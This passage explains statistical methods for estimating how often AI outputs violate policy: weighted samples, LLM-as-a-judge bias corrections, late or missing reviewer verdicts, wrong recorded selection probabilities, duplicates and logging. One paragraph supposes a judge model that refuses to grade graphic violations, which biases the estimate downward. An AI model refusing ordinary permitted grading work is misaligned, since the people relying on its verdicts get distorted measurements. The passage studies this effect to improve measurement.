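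*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this problem using Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. Any mismatch between the models' error rates produces a bias proportional to 1/J. In one simulation, J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and the shared correction was further from the truth than the judge's raw verdicts. PPI++ stayed much more stable because it used separate human labels for each model.

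The problem also occurred on real questions. When the judge Mistral Large graded biology answers, J was 0.09 for the model Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. A shared correction produced a clearly negative gap between them, although the true gap was positive. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model before sharing a correction. That requires human labels for every model, which removes much of the saving.

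### Verdicts that arrive late or never

Reviewers often haven't finished when the report is due. Suppose they work through the Neyman sample from the highest scores down, and finish the high and middle bands but only 623 of the 1,247 low-band outputs. The table shows what four ways of handling the missing verdicts would give on average.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Count missing verdicts as harmless | 0.52% |
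| Scale up by the number selected over the number reviewed | 0.76% |
| Divide by the sum of the reviewed outputs' weights | 0.96% |
| Compute the rate in each band from reviewed outputs, then weight by band size | 0.57% |

Liu warns against the second method. It assumes that the reviewed and missing outputs have the same average weight, but here the missing outputs all have the largest weights. The last method, post-stratification, works because the reviewed low-band outputs are still representative of their band.

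Post-stratification fails if the delay depends on the label. If a second reviewer has to confirm each violation, the team might have verdicts for 95% of the harmless outputs but only 70% of the violations by the deadline. The post-stratified estimate would then be about 0.44%. Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing. The team could also draw a random sixth of the missing outputs, obtain every verdict in that sample, and multiply those outputs' weights by six.

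Even a few missing verdicts can matter if their weights are large. If 5% of the low-band verdicts are missing, counting them all as violations would raise the estimate by 4.5 percentage points. Reviewers should therefore complete the low band first, although they will usually want to remove the riskiest content first.

Which outputs get verdicts can also depend on information outside the score. In a medical example from *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from a heart tracing which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The training labels came only from patients whom doctors had chosen for an invasive test. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models scored 0.74–0.77 among tested patients. Among untested patients, they scored 0.38–0.48 at predicting serious heart problems within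 30 days.

The two scores use different outcomes, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the explanation is plausible. Doctors had tested some patients with normal-looking tracings because of symptoms or blood results that the models weren't given, so these tracings looked riskier among tested patients than they were among other patients. Similarly, if reviewers start with low-scoring outputs that customers complained about, the first outputs they label will have a higher share of violations than the low-scoring band as a whole.

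A judge model can cause missing verdicts too. Suppose it refuses to grade 30% of violations because the text is too graphic, and the software replaces each refused output with another from the same band. The sample then looks complete, but the estimate averages 0.42%.

### When the recorded probability is wrong

Suppose the team records a doubled labelling rate for one band, but the software keeps selecting outputs at the old rate. The recorded π is then twice the true one, so every violation labelled in that band counts half as much as it should.

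| Band with doubled π | Horvitz–Thompson | Hájek | Sum of weights in that band | True size of band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.42% | 0.42% | 500 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 0.48% | 0.50% | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| Low | 0.53% | 0.95% | 45,000 | 90,000 |

An error in the recorded probabilities distorts the Horvitz–Thompson estimate most when it is in the high band, which holds over half of the violations. An error in the low band distorts the Hájek estimate most, because the sum of the weights falls by almost half. Post-stratification by band avoids both errors because it uses the number of outputs labelled in each band instead of the recorded probabilities.

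The weights in each band should add up to the band's size, exactly in a stratified sample and approximately with coin flips. The team should check every band, because the mistake may not show up in the total. With coin flips, an error in the high band lowers the total from 100,000 to about 99,500, well within its usual variation of about 2,600, but the sum within the high band is about eight standard errors too low.

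**Missing outputs.** An output that never reaches the log can't be selected, and a check against the log's own size won't reveal that it is missing. For example, the log may keep only the last answer when a user retries a request, losing the bad answer that prompted the retry. If 2% of outputs are missing and the logged ones have a violation rate of 0.57%, the true rate could be between 0.56% and 2.56%.

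**Duplicates.** Suppose the same answer appears 30 times in the pool, and the team draws 2% of outputs and then removes duplicates from the sample. The answer has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of being in the sample. If the team gives the remaining copy a weight of 50, the answer counts as 23 outputs on average instead of 30. The simplest solution is to label the text once but keep a separate record for every copy drawn.

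An engineer might add to the sample 20 low-band violations found through complaints. With the usual low-band weight, they would raise the estimate by 1.4 percentage points. The team should leave out any that the random draw didn't select. If the team decided before the draw to include all 20, it can give each a π of 1 and sample the rest of the band as usual.

Liu warns against applying a formula for draws with replacement to a sample drawn without replacement. In the help-page example, the bad answer that gets a quarter of all views would come up about 25 times in 100 draws with replacement. Without replacement, it can appear only once, so the same formula would estimate its contribution as 1% instead of 25%. Liu's remedy is to split each item into several copies that divide its chance of selection among them, so that a popular item can appear more than once.

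### What to log

For every run, Pinterest stores the sampled items with their weights and views by segment, the labelling model's outputs, and the versions of the model, prompt and policy. A team needs a few more records to check how the sample was drawn.

| Record | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| Number of outputs in each band, and a separate count of outputs served | Outputs missing from the log |
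| Each output's identifier, score, score version and number of copies | Changed bands and duplicates |
| Each π as computed before the draw, with the code version and random seed | Whether repeating the draw selects the same outputs |
| Every selected output, including those without a verdict, and the date of each verdict | Late, missing and replaced labels |
| Whether an output came from the random draw or was added by hand | Hand-picked additions |
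| Every verdict, including expert checks and failed attempts | Recall, false positives and refusals |

The team can then use the weights to estimate a total it already knows, such as the number of words in the whole pool. If answers were about equally long in every band and the recorded π in the low band were twice the true one, this estimate would be about 45% too low. When Pinterest replaces the model that produces its risk scores, it runs the measurement with both the old and new scores. The two estimates should agree within their sampling error, even if one has a wider interval.
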